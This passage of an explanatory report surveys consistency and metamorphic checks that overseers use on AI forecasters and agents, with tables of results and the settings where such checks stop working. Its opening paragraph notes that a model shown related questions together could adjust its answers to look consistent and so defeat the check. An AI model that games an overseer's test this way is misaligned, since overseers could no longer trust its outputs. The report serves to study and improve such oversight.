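*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models scored very well on two consistency tests. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found frequent violations in a forecasting system that used GPT-5.1 and answered each question separately. A model that sees related questions together can adjust its answers to make them consistent, which would break the fourth condition. An overseer should therefore ask the questions in separate sessions.

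Yuan and colleagues also show that removing the contradictions does not necessarily make forecasts better. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

(p − Y)²

where p is the forecast and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The table shows how three methods changed the original forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in partition violations |
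|---|---|---|
| Train a model to revise related forecasts together | −9.3% | −86% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model without this training to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. In the example with the candidate, lowering the first forecast from 70% to 50% and leaving the second at 50% would remove the contradiction. If the candidate then won, the squared error of the first forecast would be 0.25 instead of 0.09.

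Fluri and colleagues also tested legal decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added a crime to the suspect's record.

### Where the checks stop working

The table compares the settings so far with three in which the checks work less well.

| Setting | Available relation | Missing condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a web service | Page size does not change the total | State that stays still; unlimited probes | Segura and colleagues found 11 faults in two services |
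| Filtering in a web service | Adding a filter that excludes records changes the result | State that stays still; often a published list of valid values | Li and colleagues found silent failures in 44 of 61 cases without a rule that software could check |
| Booking and filing | Rewording leaves the end state equivalent | A reset, outside simulations | Gupta measured a fall in success, but with known goals |
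| Shell commands | A preview lists the files that a deletion removes | A reset, unless the harness works on a copy | Althoubi tested validation only |
| File edits | An added line elsewhere does not change the edit | None, if the harness can copy the file | Althoubi tested altered files, but with known results |
| Chess ratings | Turning a board without pawns keeps the rating | None | Fluri and colleagues found rare but large errors |
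| Forecasts | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | An executor that does not adapt, if it sees both questions | Yuan and colleagues found that consistent forecasts can be less accurate |
| Emails and payments | Number of messages equals number of customers affected | A reset | No direct test in these studies |
| Physical work | Moving goods does not change their number | A reset; cheap probes | Bhardwaj did not test physical equipment |
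| Open-ended advice | Order of the options does not change the choice | Known laws that identify a good answer | Tests of language tasks give only indirect evidence |

As with the shop's emails, the harness has to check a payment before the final step. This check will not reveal a fault in the payment service itself, such as one that makes every payment twice.

A trial on a simulated service is safer, but Li and colleagues point out that a simulator built from documentation can't reproduce faults that the documentation leaves out. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that developers still lack practical tools for checking an agent's effects on outside services and for replaying its failures.

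Physical work often follows simple laws. If a robot moves boxes from one storeroom to another, the total number should stay the same, and counting them does no harm. Repeating the job is harder because somebody has to put the boxes back, they will never be in exactly the same positions, and any broken box stays broken.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by checking decisions instead of movements. Gupta mentions earlier work that tested driving software with rotated, blurred or brightened images. Such tests alone would not reveal a worn brake or a loose wheel. Zheng and colleagues describe a method for agents that control a real or simulated body. It looks for tasks that the agent completes inefficiently.

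Asking again is easy and harmless when an agent gives open-ended advice, but often nobody knows a law that would identify a good answer. Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent which of three cities should get a new branch. Listing the cities in a different order should not change the answer, but an agent that always chose the largest city would pass that test.

People have to work out more specific relations for each task. Terragni's group reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks, but those that test more than stability probably don't cover choosing a city for a shop. The manager could propose that a lower rent in the chosen city should not make the agent reject it. But a lower rent might mean that fewer people are shopping there, and an agent that changed its answer for that reason would set off a false alarm.
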